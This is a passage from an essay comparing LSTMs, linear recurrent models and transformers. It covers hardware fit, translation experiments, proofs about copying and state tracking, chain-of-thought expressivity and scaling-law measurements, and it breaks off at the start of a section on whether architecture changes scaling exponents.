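*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which deep learning relies on. Graphics chips, designed for video games and film, turned out to be very good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

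The transformer fits this account in some ways. Almost all its computation is multiplying large matrices, and hardware influenced even the form of its attention. Bahdanau and colleagues had scored words with a small network. Vaswani and colleagues switched to dot products, which need about the same arithmetic in theory but run much faster because programmers had already optimised matrix multiplication. Without the division by √*d<sub>k</sub>*, dot products do worse than the small network when keys are long, so the division partly repairs a weakness of the faster method.

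Recurrent networks could use graphics chips, but less easily than transformers could. Sutskever and colleagues found a single chip too slow, at about 1,700 words a second. They put each of their network's four layers on its own chip and used four more to choose the output words. The eight chips processed 6,300 words a second, less than four times the speed of one, and training took about ten days.

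Hooker notes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the transformer's success came from luck in the hardware. Her clearest example of an idea that hardware held back is the capsule network, an image-recognition design whose unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for multiplying tables of numbers. A nonlinear recurrent network has a further problem, because its steps must run in order on any machine. A different chip could make each step faster, but it couldn't run them all at once. So part of the disadvantage that looks like bad luck with hardware comes from the recurrent design itself and would remain on any highly parallel computer.

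Hardware also doesn't explain why attention raised BLEU by several points in 2014, since the network was still recurrent and trained more slowly with attention than without it. Hardware may still explain why the transformer displaced recurrent networks with attention.

Hardware can also change to suit research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available and so create a market for them. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that adapting hardware to research can entrench the dominant approach. If chip makers optimise for transformers, other approaches that might do better in the long run will look worse than they are.

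### A recurrent translator with the transformer's training

A new architecture usually arrives with new training methods, so gains from the training are easily credited to the design. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two by giving Google's recurrent translator the techniques introduced with the transformer and other recent systems. Two of the team, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had also worked on the transformer, so their version of it was unlikely to be a weak baseline.

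Their system, RNMT+, has six LSTM layers that read the source sentence in both directions and eight that write the translation. It kept attention to the source but used four heads where Google's system had one. Chen and colleagues also changed the training:

- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each LSTM cell so that their average and spread stay steady.
- Label smoothing trains the network to leave a little probability, here a tenth, spread over the whole vocabulary.
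- Synchronous training makes all the chips finish their share of the sentences before the weights change, with a learning rate that starts low and rises.

RNMT+ and the transformers ran in the same software on the same data, but the score for Google's older system came from its original paper.

| System | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU | Chips | Training time (French, German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
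| Google's older recurrent system | 38.95 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Transformer, base size | 39.43 | 27.26 | 16 | 90 hours, 17 hours |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 16 | 120 hours, 48 hours |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 32 | 120 hours, 40 hours |

The improved recurrent system beat both transformers on both language pairs, although the older one had trailed the big transformer by 1.8 points in French and 3.3 in German. The final margins of 0.3 and 0.6 points are small, however. Chen and colleagues measured how much the scores varied near the end of each run, but this doesn't show how much they would differ if the systems were retrained from scratch. It is safer to call the result a draw, which is still surprising because many people were about to abandon the recurrent design.

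They then removed one technique at a time from each system and measured French again:

| Technique removed | RNMT+ | Transformer, big |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.00 | 40.73 |
| Label smoothing | 40.33 | 40.49 |
| Multiple heads | 40.44 | 39.83 |
| Synchronous training | 39.68 | Training became unstable |
| Layer normalisation | Training became unstable | Training became unstable |

Both designs depended on the same techniques, and the transformer could not train reliably without two of them. A 2017 comparison of a transformer with an older LSTM was therefore partly a comparison of two generations of training methods. The obstacle view predicts this kind of result, in which most of the gap closes once the LSTM gets the same techniques. But one of those techniques was extra attention heads, so attention still accounts for some of the improvement.

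The experiment also gives a rough measure of the hardware gain. RNMT+ uses slightly less arithmetic per sentence than the big transformer (28.1 billion operations against 31.2 billion for a forward pass over 50 tokens each way), but each chip processed 30 sentences a second with RNMT+ and 50 with the transformer. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the same chip did almost twice as much arithmetic per second with the transformer. Chen and colleagues made up the difference by using twice as many chips for RNMT+. To reach a similar score, the recurrent system used 2 times the chip time for French and 1.7 times for German, which a well-funded group could afford.

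Combining the designs worked best. A transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 in French, while a recurrent encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. Chen and colleagues inferred that the transformer is better at encoding a sentence and that carrying a state from word to word helps in generating one. Stacking transformer layers on top of the recurrent encoder raised the score to 41.67.

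### Why sentences do not settle long contexts

The draw applies to recurrent networks *with attention*. RNMT+ could look up any source word directly, so its LSTM state never had to hold the whole English sentence. The decoder relied on its state for the French it had already written, and this worked at least as well as the transformer's attention to its own output. But Bahdanau and colleagues estimate that most sentences in such tests have only 15 to 40 words, well within the 50 or so tokens over which the LSTM language model in the previous section tracked word order.

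At these lengths, a direct route to earlier words may offer little advantage. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) tested whether translation models made verbs agree with distant subjects. Transformers had much higher BLEU scores than the recurrent systems but were about as accurate on the long-range cases. Adding attention heads substantially improved the transformer's accuracy, so accuracy depended on the number of heads as well as the length of the route.

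A language model that continues a long document has no separate source sentence to consult. To use a name that last appeared 2,000 tokens ago, an LSTM without attention must have kept it in its state since then, whereas a transformer with a long enough context can look it up. The sentence tests of 2018 didn't require either design to recall anything from that far back.

The hardware penalty may also be larger for long texts, because a chip can fit fewer of them at once. The computation attention needs also rises steeply with length, so the net effect depends on the model and the chip. Chen and colleagues' factor of about 2 comes from single sentences and networks with just under 400 million weights, and they did not test whether it holds for longer texts or larger networks.

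## What each design can and cannot compute

The translation tests of 2018 used sentences short enough for either design. For longer inputs, a proof can sometimes settle whether *any* setting of a network's weights could do a task. As the cup game showed, these proofs don't all favour the newer design.

### Copying with a fixed-size state

Suppose a recurrent network reads a list of random tokens once and then has to write it out using only its state after the last token. If two different lists leave it in the same state, it writes the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. A network with *S* possible states can therefore copy at most *S* lists correctly. With a vocabulary of *D* tokens there are *D<sup>L</sup>* lists of length *L*, so the share it copies correctly is at most *S* / *D<sup>L</sup>*.

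A random token from a 50,000-word vocabulary carries log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A network whose state is 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 16,000 bits, or at most about 1,025 such tokens. It can correctly copy no more than one in 46,000 of the possible lists of 1,026 tokens, and each further token divides that fraction by 50,000.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this bound for every model with a fixed-size state, including the LSTM and Mamba. The proof allows any number of weights and any amount of computation per step, and it relies on no unproved conjecture. But it assumes random tokens, and ordinary text is easier to compress. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to a loss of 2.40, or about 3.5 bits per token. A recurrent network that compressed text equally well could in principle fit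 about 4,600 tokens into the same state.

A larger state also raises the limit, and it takes fairly little memory. A million random tokens need about 976,000 sixteen-bit numbers, or two megabytes, which is tiny compared with the weights of a modern language model. The bound doesn't show whether a network could be trained to pack a text into its state and unpack it again.

A transformer needs the memory too, but its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues showed how two layers could use that memory to copy. The network takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original, and writes the token that followed it. If it has just written "to the station and", it finds those words in the sentence about Maria and writes "then".

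This method can fail when the same run occurs twice with different continuations. In a random string of *L* letters, the chance that any five-letter run repeats is below *L*<sup>2</sup> / 26<sup>5</sup>, which is under 1 percent for 300 letters and about 8 percent for 1,000. Longer runs make repeats rarer, and the required network width grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

### What trained networks recall

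Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they could get to train. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of 300 letters.

The counting argument can't explain that failure. Three hundred random letters carry about 1,400 bits, which fit in 90 sixteen-bit numbers, and an LSTM of that size has many more numbers in its state. The failure seems to come from training, so this result is more relevant to the second question than the first.

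In another test, all the networks learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters and were then tested on longer ones. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers declined gradually, and one with a special way of marking positions stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. To check whether this transformer used the lookup method, Jelassi and colleagues put repeated runs of letters in the strings. Its accuracy stayed steady with repeats of four letters but started to fall at five, as one would expect if it was matching runs of about that length.

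The recurrent models' performance on a lookup task also depended on the order of the input. Each network received a text and a short key, and had to write what followed the key in the text. When the key came after the text, the recurrent models did badly on texts longer than those in training, because they had to store everything before seeing the key. When the key came first, they could ignore everything that didn't match it, and they handled the longer texts perfectly, beating two of the transformer versions.

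Models trained on ordinary text showed a similar difference. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models trained on the same text. They gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

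Average perplexity can hide a weakness in recall because few tokens depend on it. To measure this, Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that completed a word pair seen earlier in the same text but rare in training. For example, "Rice" counts if it follows "Tim" in a text that has already mentioned "Tim Rice". These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between attention and the other designs.

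The rivals were mostly gated convolutions, which blend earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance and then multiply the results by gates. They also included RWKV, which researchers usually describe as recurrent. These are the perplexities for models with about 360 million weights:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
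| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on everything except recall. Size didn't make up for weak recall. A transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model twenty times as large.

Arora and colleagues proved that, to answer many lookups at once, gated convolutions need more width as the text grows, because their blending weights don't adapt to where the matching words are. Part of this explanation doesn't apply to LSTMs, which they didn't test, because an LSTM's gates respond to the input, although its fixed state still limits it. Earlier artificial tests didn't reveal the weakness in gated convolutions because they used a small vocabulary and included only one question per text.

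### The limit on a transformer of fixed depth

Merrill and Sabharwal obtained their limit on transformers by comparing them with circuits made of threshold gates. Such a gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. As the input gets longer, the circuits can get wider, up to some fixed power of the input's length, but the number of stages between input and output stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC<sup>0</sup>.

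A transformer fits this description because attention over a long text mainly has to add up many values, and a few stages of threshold gates can add up any number of values at once. If each layer takes a fixed number of stages, so does a fixed number of layers.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, that is a fixed multiple of 20 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reached the same conclusion for precision far higher than is practical, so the limit can't easily be avoided by using more precise arithmetic.

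The cup game illustrates why depth matters. Suppose the ball starts under cup 1, and then cups 1 and 3 are swapped, followed by 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. A recurrent network can update the ball's position from 1 to 3, then to 5, and leave it there for the last swap.

In a transformer, each layer can use only what the layer below has produced. Suppose the network is tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups as the cups are swapped. If layer 4 computes that the ball is under cup 3 after the first swap, the network can't combine that result with the second swap until layer 5. At one swap per layer, a network with 30 layers can track about 30 swaps.

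Combining the swaps in pairs, as described earlier, takes far fewer layers than handling one swap per layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. The depth that transformers needed in training closely matched the theory. Under that rule, doubling the number of layers that can handle 1,000 swaps should be enough for a million. Any fixed depth still limits state tracking.

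It also rests on the unproved conjecture mentioned earlier. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in the class NC<sup>1</sup>, which roughly contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could solve it, the two classes would be the same, contrary to the conjecture. The proof of the copying bound doesn't rely on any such conjecture.

Trained transformers can struggle even on tasks the theorem doesn't rule out. Merrill and colleagues compared three tracking tasks, each with 60 possible situations. The first was close to the five-cup game, where order matters. Order also mattered in the second, but that task was within TC<sup>0</sup>. The third was addition that wraps around at 60. The transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on both order-sensitive tasks. For the one within TC<sup>0</sup>, either this kind of network can't express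 the fixed-depth solution, or training has trouble finding it.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to a transformer that answers immediately after reading. Language models often write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. In the cup game, the model could write the ball's position after every swap, using the text as a recurrent state. For each new position, attention only has to find the previous position and the next swap, so the number of layers no longer has to grow with the list.

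How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed several cases:

| Steps for an input of *n* tokens | Rough number when *n* is 1,000 | What the transformer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of *n* | 10 | Little, and no known reasoning problem where it helps |
| *n* | 1,000 | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup game |
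| *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 | Whether one point can reach another through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The gains in the table assume an idealised form of attention, which is split equally among the best matches, along with small changes to masking and normalisation. They are gains in what a model could compute with suitable weights, whether or not training finds those weights.

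For 1,000 swaps, the model has to write about 1,000 extra tokens. At roughly two operations per weight per token, a model with 10 billion weights would do 20 trillion operations to write them. Reading the list may take just as much arithmetic, but the model can read all the swaps in parallel and has to write the positions one after another. A small recurrent network could look up each new position in a table of fifty entries. The harder problems can require an unmanageable number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

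*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within TC<sup>0</sup>, while those with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine. It also mentions work on the minimum number of steps that particular problems require, so better prompting won't always shorten the chain. A transformer can also run the same layers repeatedly on its internal numbers before it produces a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as another way to add sequential computation, and cites proofs that a small number of repetitions can do more than a written chain with the same number of steps.

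Writing intermediate steps can make up for a transformer's weakness, but it doesn't solve the copying problem for an LSTM or other recurrent network whose state is too small. Everything the network writes after reading the list depends on its state at the end of the list, so the counting argument still applies. The network would have to read the list again or have the part it needs specified in advance.

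Writing out intermediate steps doesn't change a transformer's architecture, so the ability it lacked without them was missing partly because of how people used the model. This fits the bottleneck view better than one would expect from the original theorem. But someone paying for a million intermediate tokens may reasonably say that the model lacks the ability in practice.

### Recurrent designs differ too

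A recurrent state doesn't guarantee that a network can keep track of things. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compared the LSTM with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design that many people treated as nearly equivalent. The networks had to recognise strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s.

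An LSTM can add 1 to a memory cell for each *a*, subtract 1 for each *b*, and check whether the result is zero. A GRU can't count this way because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1. The state stays in that range, so the values that represent higher counts must be closer together, until rounding makes them indistinguishable. A plain tanh network has a similar problem.

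After training on strings with up to 100 of each letter, the LSTM worked well up to 256. The GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra *b* once they had 39 or more *a*'s. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87. The LSTM's counter wasn't perfect, because it might go up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, and the error built up over long strings.

The earlier conclusion that the LSTM's advantage over plain networks came mostly from easier training needs qualifying, because the LSTM also made counting easier to represent. But Weiss and colleagues found that a plain network can count if it uses rectified linear units instead of tanh, so gates aren't essential for counting.

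Whether these networks can count without limit depends on what finite precision means. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that one-layer rectified linear networks with finite precision are only as powerful as a machine with a fixed number of states, which can't count forever. The two papers seem to differ over whether a number may grow indefinitely. On real hardware, adding 1 to a standard 32-bit floating-point number stops changing it at about 16.8 million, so even the LSTM has a limit.

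Linear recurrent models such as Mamba have a different weakness. Merrill and colleagues write their update as:

*h<sub>t</sub>* = *A<sub>t</sub> h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *B<sub>t</sub> x<sub>t</sub>*

In Mamba, *A<sub>t</sub>* is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier. Multiplying by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then by 3. With cup swaps, the order can change the result. If the ball is under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3, but the reverse order moves it to cup 2.

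Stacking several layers with nonlinear functions between them helps on short lists. But shallow threshold circuits can compute long products of diagonal matrices, so the whole stack remains within TC<sup>0</sup>, like a transformer.

Some of these models can't track whether a light is on after a series of switch flips. A model could do this by starting with 1 and multiplying by −1 at every flip, so that the sign shows whether the light is on, but Mamba's multipliers are normally positive. *M²RNN* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed this problem by allowing multipliers between −1 and 1. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) proves that a single diagonal layer with finite precision still can't track any set of reversible changes whose result depends on their order, even if its multipliers are complex numbers. Several layers can express more, but training often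 fails to find the solution.

Merrill and colleagues avoided the problem by making *A<sub>t</sub>* a full table that depends on the input. A swap can then exchange two numbers in the state. One such layer learned their version of the cup game at every length they tested, as did a simple recurrent network.

### How much parallelism a model has to give up

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Large training runs need parallel computation, so the parallelism that made transformers easy to scale might also restrict what they can compute. They called this idea speculative. They also suggested that the restriction might help learning by ruling out some bad solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

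The repaired linear layer suggests that the trade-off is fairly mild, at least for state tracking. A computer can combine the layer's tables in pairs, as with the swaps, so it needs about ten rounds where an LSTM needs 1,024 sequential steps. The layer is still less parallel than a transformer layer, which needs the same number of rounds for any length, but the gap is much smaller than the LSTM's.

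Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) that fixed depth is still a serious problem. They argue that each update to a model's picture of a situation ends up in a higher layer, so the lower layers can't use it when the model reads the next token.

In one example, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first treated this as a river bank and advised against sandals, then said Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Researchers found that a smaller model represented "bank" ambiguously in its lower layers and as a river bank in its higher ones. If the lower layers start processing the cash-machine question without the higher layers' interpretation, they may use the usual association between banks and cash machines.

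This is a plausible account of one error, but Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make it much less often. Another of their examples fits the theory less well. A Gemini model that reasons in writing chose 42 as its secret number, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. They say the number was still in the text available to the model. If so, the model could have looked it up and didn't need a hidden state to remember it.

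Mozer and colleagues' argument about efficiency is stronger. They call written reasoning "a cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, since it uses tokens to keep track of ordinary facts. They also argue that repeating a transformer's layers doesn't let it track state indefinitely, because the state still moves up through the layers with each new token. They prefer connections that carry information from the higher layers back to the lower ones as the model reads, but training would then have to proceed step by step.

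Mozer and colleagues say that any model that can train fully in parallel is limited in how it updates its state. Yet they recommend, among other directions, a linear recurrent design with negative multipliers, which trains in parallel and can track more than an ordinary transformer. The practical question is therefore how much sequential computation a task needs, and the cup game needs less than an LSTM uses.

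### Why "more capable" is not a single ranking

For copying and state tracking, the results so far give this comparison:

| Design | Copy a random text of any length | Follow five cups through any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | Yes |
| Mamba | No | No, if the conjecture is right |
| Transformer that answers at once | Almost always, up to very great lengths | No, if the conjecture is right |
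| Transformer that writes out its steps | Almost always, up to very great lengths | Yes, with about one token per swap |

Without writing out intermediate steps, an LSTM and a transformer can each compute some things the other can't. Writing out its steps lets the transformer compute what only the LSTM could before, but this takes extra computation that the LSTM doesn't need. Mixed designs such as Olmo Hybrid are meant to combine both abilities in one network.

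*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that transformers and linear recurrent models cover overlapping but different parts of TC<sup>0</sup>, so neither can do everything the other can. For example, linear recurrent models can easily remember the last value written to a memory while ignoring the inputs between the write and the read. Transformers can fail at this task.

The recall results apply fairly directly to ordinary text, which is full of names and numbers that a reader has to look up. It is harder to judge how far the state-tracking results apply. A story seldom makes hundreds of changes to the same few objects, and a model can follow two characters' locations separately, which keeps each chain of changes short. Merrill and colleagues also point out that an existing test of tracking objects in text isn't in the hard class, but that a similar task with slightly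 different wording is. Running a long computer program without writing anything down is a better example of where the limit could matter.

The theorems are also a poor guide to when a trained network will fail. The LSTM couldn't learn to copy 1,400 bits, although its state had room for them, and transformers needed extra layers for a task that fixed-depth circuits can do. In both cases, training limited the network more than the proven bound did.

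## Whether more compute would have closed the gap

An LSTM that does badly at one size might still catch up with a bigger training run, so the important question is how the extra compute it needs changes with scale. The few direct measurements suggest that it grows, which favours the view that the transformer added an ability in practice. But these measurements come from small models or from speech, and researchers disagree about whether a change of design normally affects how fast loss falls with scale.

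### Early and late tokens

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained both LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, about 23 billion tokens, in stretches of 1,024. They compared models with equal numbers of weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and measured the loss at each position in the stretch. Amodei was one of the paper's ten authors, and his later remark that an LSTM's slope "would be different" may come from this work.

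The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but fell behind on later ones. The LSTM's loss leveled off within about the first hundred tokens, while the transformer's kept falling to the end of the context. Two years earlier, Khandelwal and colleagues had found much the same limit in an LSTM, which used about 200 tokens of context regardless of its size.

This result shows fairly precisely where the LSTM falls short. It predicts as well as a transformer with the same number of parameters when there is little earlier text to use, but does worse on later tokens. However, the comparison is by model size, so it doesn't show how much compute an LSTM would need to close that gap.

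For transformers, the paper did fit a power law relating loss to compute. The exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. With the number of weights held fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. That result encouraged the idea that architecture matters little, but all of those networks were transformers.

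Later researchers corrected the paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan's fit implied that a thousandfold increase in compute should go into a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the model Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow equally, by about 32 times each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises later explanations for the difference: Kaplan's models were small, the count of weights left out the token embeddings, and the learning rate warmed up over the same number of steps at every model size.

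The corrections don't overturn the LSTM result, but they show how much a fitted exponent can vary with the data and the fitting method. For transformers alone, published compute exponents range from Kaplan's 0.050 to Hoffmann's 0.154. The two papers used different data and tokenizers, and Kaplan's formula sets no lower limit on the loss. A difference between an LSTM's exponent and a transformer's is therefore meaningful only if the same people trained both models on the same data and fitted the exponents in the same way.

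### Two slopes for speech

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) made that kind of comparison at Amazon, using 23,000 hours of voice commands from people's homes. Each network received 100 lists of numbers per second of sound, and had to reproduce the latest list and predict the next nine. The two networks differed only in their middle layers, which were LSTM layers in one and transformer layers in the other.

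The LSTM's loss and the transformer's loss fell towards the same floor, 0.306. The loss above that floor fell as compute to the power −0.167 for the LSTM and −0.197 for the transformer, so halving it took 63.5 times the compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times with the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to pull ahead as the models grew.

The two designs share a loss floor, so more compute would always let the LSTM reach the transformer's loss eventually, but the extra compute it needs keeps growing because the slopes differ. Both findings call for caution, because the paper describes one learning-rate schedule for both designs at every size, and a schedule that suits a small LSTM may not suit a large one.

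### Why the multiple grows

The effect of unequal slopes follows from a little algebra. Suppose both designs approach the same floor *E*, and their losses above it are:

New design: *L* − *E* = *A* × *C*<sup>−*a*</sup>

Old design: *L* − *E* = *B* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*C* is training compute, *a* and *b* are the scaling exponents, and *A* and *B* are constants. To find how much compute the old design needs to match the new one, set the two losses equal:

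*B* × *C*<sub>old</sub><sup>−*b*</sup> = *A* × *C*<sub>new</sub><sup>−*a*</sup>

Solving for the old design's compute and dividing by the new design's gives the compute-equivalent gain:

*C*<sub>old</sub> / *C*<sub>new</sub> = (*B* / *A*)<sup>1/*b*</sup> × *C*<sub>new</sub><sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>

If the exponents are equal, the last power is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If *a* is greater than *b*, the gain grows without limit as a power of compute.

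With the speech exponents, *a*/*b* − 1 is about 0.18. If a transformer is trained with a thousand times the compute at which the two designs break even, an LSTM would need about 3.5 times as much compute as the transformer to match it. At a million times the break-even compute, the LSTM would need about 12 times as much. The extra compute would be expensive, but a determined company could pay for it.

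### The measurement on text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on web text, and the difference in slopes was about twice as large. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and their LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTMs followed a 2017 recipe chosen to represent strong practice just before transformers took over. They had one layer because two layers did worse at every size tested and scaled more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017.

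They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

| Design | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | −0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | −0.089 |
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | −0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times the transformer's compute to get within 2.5. The formula accounts for this increase. The transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the second level as the first, and the exponents give *a*/*b* − 1 = 0.39. Raising 27 to the power 0.39 gives about 3.6, which is roughly the ratio of 29 to 7.9.

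Gundlach and colleagues got the figure of 7.9 from fitted curves, and got 5.9 when they compared individual training runs. The figure of 29 seems to rely on extending the LSTM curve beyond the models they trained. At 40 tokens per weight and six operations per weight per token, their largest LSTM took about 10<sup>17</sup> operations to train, but the fitted curve doesn't reach the second level until nearly 10<sup>18</sup>.

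Extending the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a multiple of about 77. That is in the neighbourhood of two earlier estimates the paper cites, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50. Extending them to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's split of compute | 352 | 72% |
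| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain stays the same at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

If we accept the curves, the factor of 352 understates the difference between the two designs, because it compares an LSTM that divides its compute well between size and data with a transformer that divides it badly. To match a 2017-style transformer with the better split, the LSTM would need about 1,300 times the compute (352 × 3.7). But the curves are also furthest from any LSTM actually trained at this point.

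### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest LSTM and a 2023 model are about five orders of magnitude apart. Epoch AI, which discussed the earlier version of the paper, calls projecting across that range "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the widening of the gap might depend on the scale at which it is measured.

The distance matters so much because, under the formula, an LSTM exponent of 0.067 means that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Five such increases multiply it by 87. If the true exponent were 0.073, they would multiply it by only 23. Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test, widening or narrowing the difference between the exponents by a quarter. With the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held at its measured value, the total of 3,360 could range from 485 to 35,860.

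Poor tuning of the LSTM could easily make an exponent wrong by that much. The team searched for the best learning rate at eleven sizes, testing eight candidates at each in short trial runs, but took most other settings from the 2017 recipe. One setting they did change was dropout, which discourages memorisation. The recipe called for it, but turning it off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own fitted curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is about as large as the whole gap at the first loss level.

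A mistake would change the slope if it did more harm as the model grew, but not if it harmed every size equally. The paper does not rule out "golden" settings that would narrow the gap.

The make-up of the small models is another reason for doubt. The largest LSTM has 20.5 million weights, and its token table, with 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, takes up about 19.3 million of them. That leaves about 1.2 million for the LSTM layer itself, whereas more than half of the largest transformer's weights are in its layers. The transformers also got deeper as they got wider, while the LSTM stayed at one layer. One layer was reasonable at this size, since Droppo and Elibol got their best results with one layer for every 256 units of width. But at a budget of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the curve still describes a one-layer LSTM, which nobody would build.

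Some features of the experiment favour the LSTM instead. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, and Kaplan's LSTMs were weakest on tokens further in than that. The LSTM's training signal travelled back only 32 steps, but this may not have been a handicap, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that changing this distance didn't change how much context their model used. The experiment is still useful despite its short texts. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens to reproduce several of the standard results for transformers.

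Still, short texts can hide the most important possibility, that the LSTM's loss has a higher floor than the transformer's. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds its theory partly on the fact that the next token becomes less uncertain with more preceding text. If an LSTM gains nothing from text beyond a few hundred tokens, its loss can never fall below the uncertainty that those tokens leave, while the loss of a transformer with a longer context can. A transformer could then reach some losses that an LSTM could not reach with any amount of compute, so the multiple would be infinite at those losses.

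Gundlach's team found a floor near 1.9 for all three designs. However, their models stopped more than two units above it, and assuming any floor between 1.6 and 2.2 gave similar exponents. So the data can't rule out a slightly higher floor for the LSTM, particularly with texts of 128 tokens.

I think the direction of the result is fairly safe. Kaplan's comparison by position, the speech experiment and the text experiment used different methods and measured different things, and in all of them the LSTM fell behind as the demands on it grew. The size of the gap at modern scales is closer to a guess, because existing measurements are consistent with both a multiple of 50 and a multiple of 5,000.

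### Can a design change the exponent?

Before these results, researchers usually assumed that a new architecture shifts the loss curve without changing its slope. Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that the exponent, which sets the slope, changed little between architectures, and many researchers still treat that as the rule. If the rule holds, the LSTM's slope was either an exception or a sign of bad tuning, and the next architecture should only reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor.

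Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theory of why slopes should be fixed. They divide the loss that training can still remove into three parts:

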